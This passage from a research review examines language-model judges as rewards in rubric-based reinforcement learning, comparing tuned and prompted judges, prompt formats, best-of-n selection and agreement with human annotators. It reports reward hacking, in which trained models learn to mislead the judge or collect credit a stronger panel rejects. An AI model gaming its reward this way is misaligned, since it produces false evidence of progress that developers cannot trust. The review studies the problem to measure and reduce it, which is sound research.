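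One experiment in the study compares tuned and prompted judges directly. The team trained models against the original Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before scoring but had no tuning as a judge. Qwen3-4B's scores for these models rose quickly, while the reference's scores rose only a little. Training against a distilled version of Qwen3-4B raised the reference's scores much more, so tuning clearly mattered. But at least some of the larger gain came from misleading the reference, so it doesn't show that tuned judges train better models. The study did not train a model against a prompted gpt-oss-120b, which would have been the natural test of a strong prompted judge. Limited compute may be the reason, since even the small reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the model in training.

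### Training against prompted judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained against two prompted judges, GPT-4o mini and the large gpt-oss-120b. The judge checks each reply against a rubric, and the reward depends on the share of criteria met. Both models were tested independently on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained against GPT-4o mini peaked at a HealthBench score of 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained against gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

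The paper also takes the criteria that the training judge newly credits to the model and calculates what share of them a stronger panel of judges rejects. If the training judge credits 40 new criteria and the panel accepts only 30 of them, a quarter of the apparent progress is false. Training with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger prompted judge, lowered this share and so reduced reward hacking, but the panel still rejected some newly credited criteria throughout training.

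How a developer asks a prompted judge for its verdict also affects training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues varied this with two untuned judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained two models with under 2 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models on four tests, giving 16 comparisons for each change. They also measured the judges' accuracy against labels from three stronger models, in eight settings.

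| Change to the judge's instructions | Judge's accuracy | Trained model's results |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Mixed: lower for gpt-oss-20b, mostly higher for Qwen2.5-3B | Better in 10 of 16 |
| Verdict first, then a critique | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | Best of three formats in 12 of 16, counting ties |
| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | Lower in 7 of 8 | Better in only 6 of 16 |

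The reward in these experiments is the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for the benefit question gives a weight of 5 to explaining the consequences, 3 to leaving the choice with the user and 2 to stating the law. Two replies that only explain the consequences each get 0.5 under true-or-false verdicts, even if one explanation is much better. If the judge instead scores the explanations 9 and 6 out of 10, the replies get 0.45 and 0.30.

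GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so ties waste training data. Under the standard format, 26% to 38% of reply pairs had identical rewards, and scoring from 0 to 10 reduced that share in all eight settings. Coarse rewards also led Wang and colleagues to build rewards from rankings in RRC.

The gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training is clearest with gpt-oss-20b. Scoring from 0 to 10 instead of on a coarser scale made this judge less accurate in all four of its settings, yet the models trained against it did better in seven of eight comparisons. Accuracy on the two scales is not strictly comparable, because a 0-to-10 score that is one point off still counts as 90% right. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B judge, the finer scale gave better trained models in only three of eight comparisons, so it seems to help mainly when the judge can use it well.

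The evidence on critiques is weaker. A critique written after the verdict cannot influence it, so any advantage over a bare verdict must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter trained model. Putting the verdict first scored higher than putting the critique first on three of four tests, but only by 0.001 to 0.009, and scored lower on the fourth by 0.035. These results are consistent with the finding that distilled reasoning helps, because the critiques here were brief justifications from untuned judges, while the best judges in Liu and colleagues' study had learned to write nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

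Judging all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but it can remove much of the training signal. In one scientific setting with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, it raised the share of tied pairs from 26.3% to 63.6%. All eight replies received the same reward in 33.8% of groups, up from 2.6%, and those groups taught the model nothing. The effect on the trained model was much smaller, with its score on one science test falling from 0.558 to 0.547. The Qwen judge also marked more criteria as met, especially those early or in the middle of the list, while gpt-oss-20b was much less affected.

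### Choosing and revising replies without training

A judge can also improve replies without changing the model that writes them. Zhang and colleagues had two prompted judges, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, pick the best of several replies from a fixed model. The chosen reply beat a single sampled reply in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 when the judges chose from four replies and 17.2 points when they chose from 40.

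In another test, the judge gave feedback on a reply and the model revised it once, which raised scores by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Qwen3-30B's feedback helped more than gpt-oss-20b's in every comparison. Results were less reliable when the judge scored unfinished replies and the model continued only the promising ones. This kind of search lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on scientific questions from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8, but the largest search raised its score on medical questions from 52.2 to 66.0.

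These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in ordinary use, because the judge that picked the replies had the same rubric as the grader, and nobody has a rubric for every question a user might ask. Choosing among replies is still safer than training in one respect, because the model never learns to write more of what the judge overrates. However, a larger pool gives the judge more chances to pick a reply it overrates.

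### Whether people would approve

Nearly all of these results rely on a language model as the final authority, often gpt-oss-120b. It was the reference for Liu and colleagues, the stronger training judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and the grader for Zhang and colleagues, who also used it as one of the three models that labelled their data. Since a trained model learned to mislead it in the first study, its high grades in the others are only moderate evidence of quality, and even weaker evidence that people would like the replies.

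*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small direct check in which four language-model judges and a group of human annotators compared a model's replies from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The table gives the majority verdicts, in percent.

| Who judged | Trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
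| Language models | 63.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| People | 50.7 | 40.6 | 8.7 |

When they had a preference, both people and judges favoured the trained model more than 80% of the time. But people saw no difference in about two-fifths of the comparisons, compared with less than a quarter for the judges. Training against a judge that reports preferences where people have none can change the model in ways that nobody asked for. The annotators were not experts, and the paper treats the comparison as a rough check.

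When a language model is the reference on contested questions, such as the one about the benefit, its scores also don't show whose standard they reflect.
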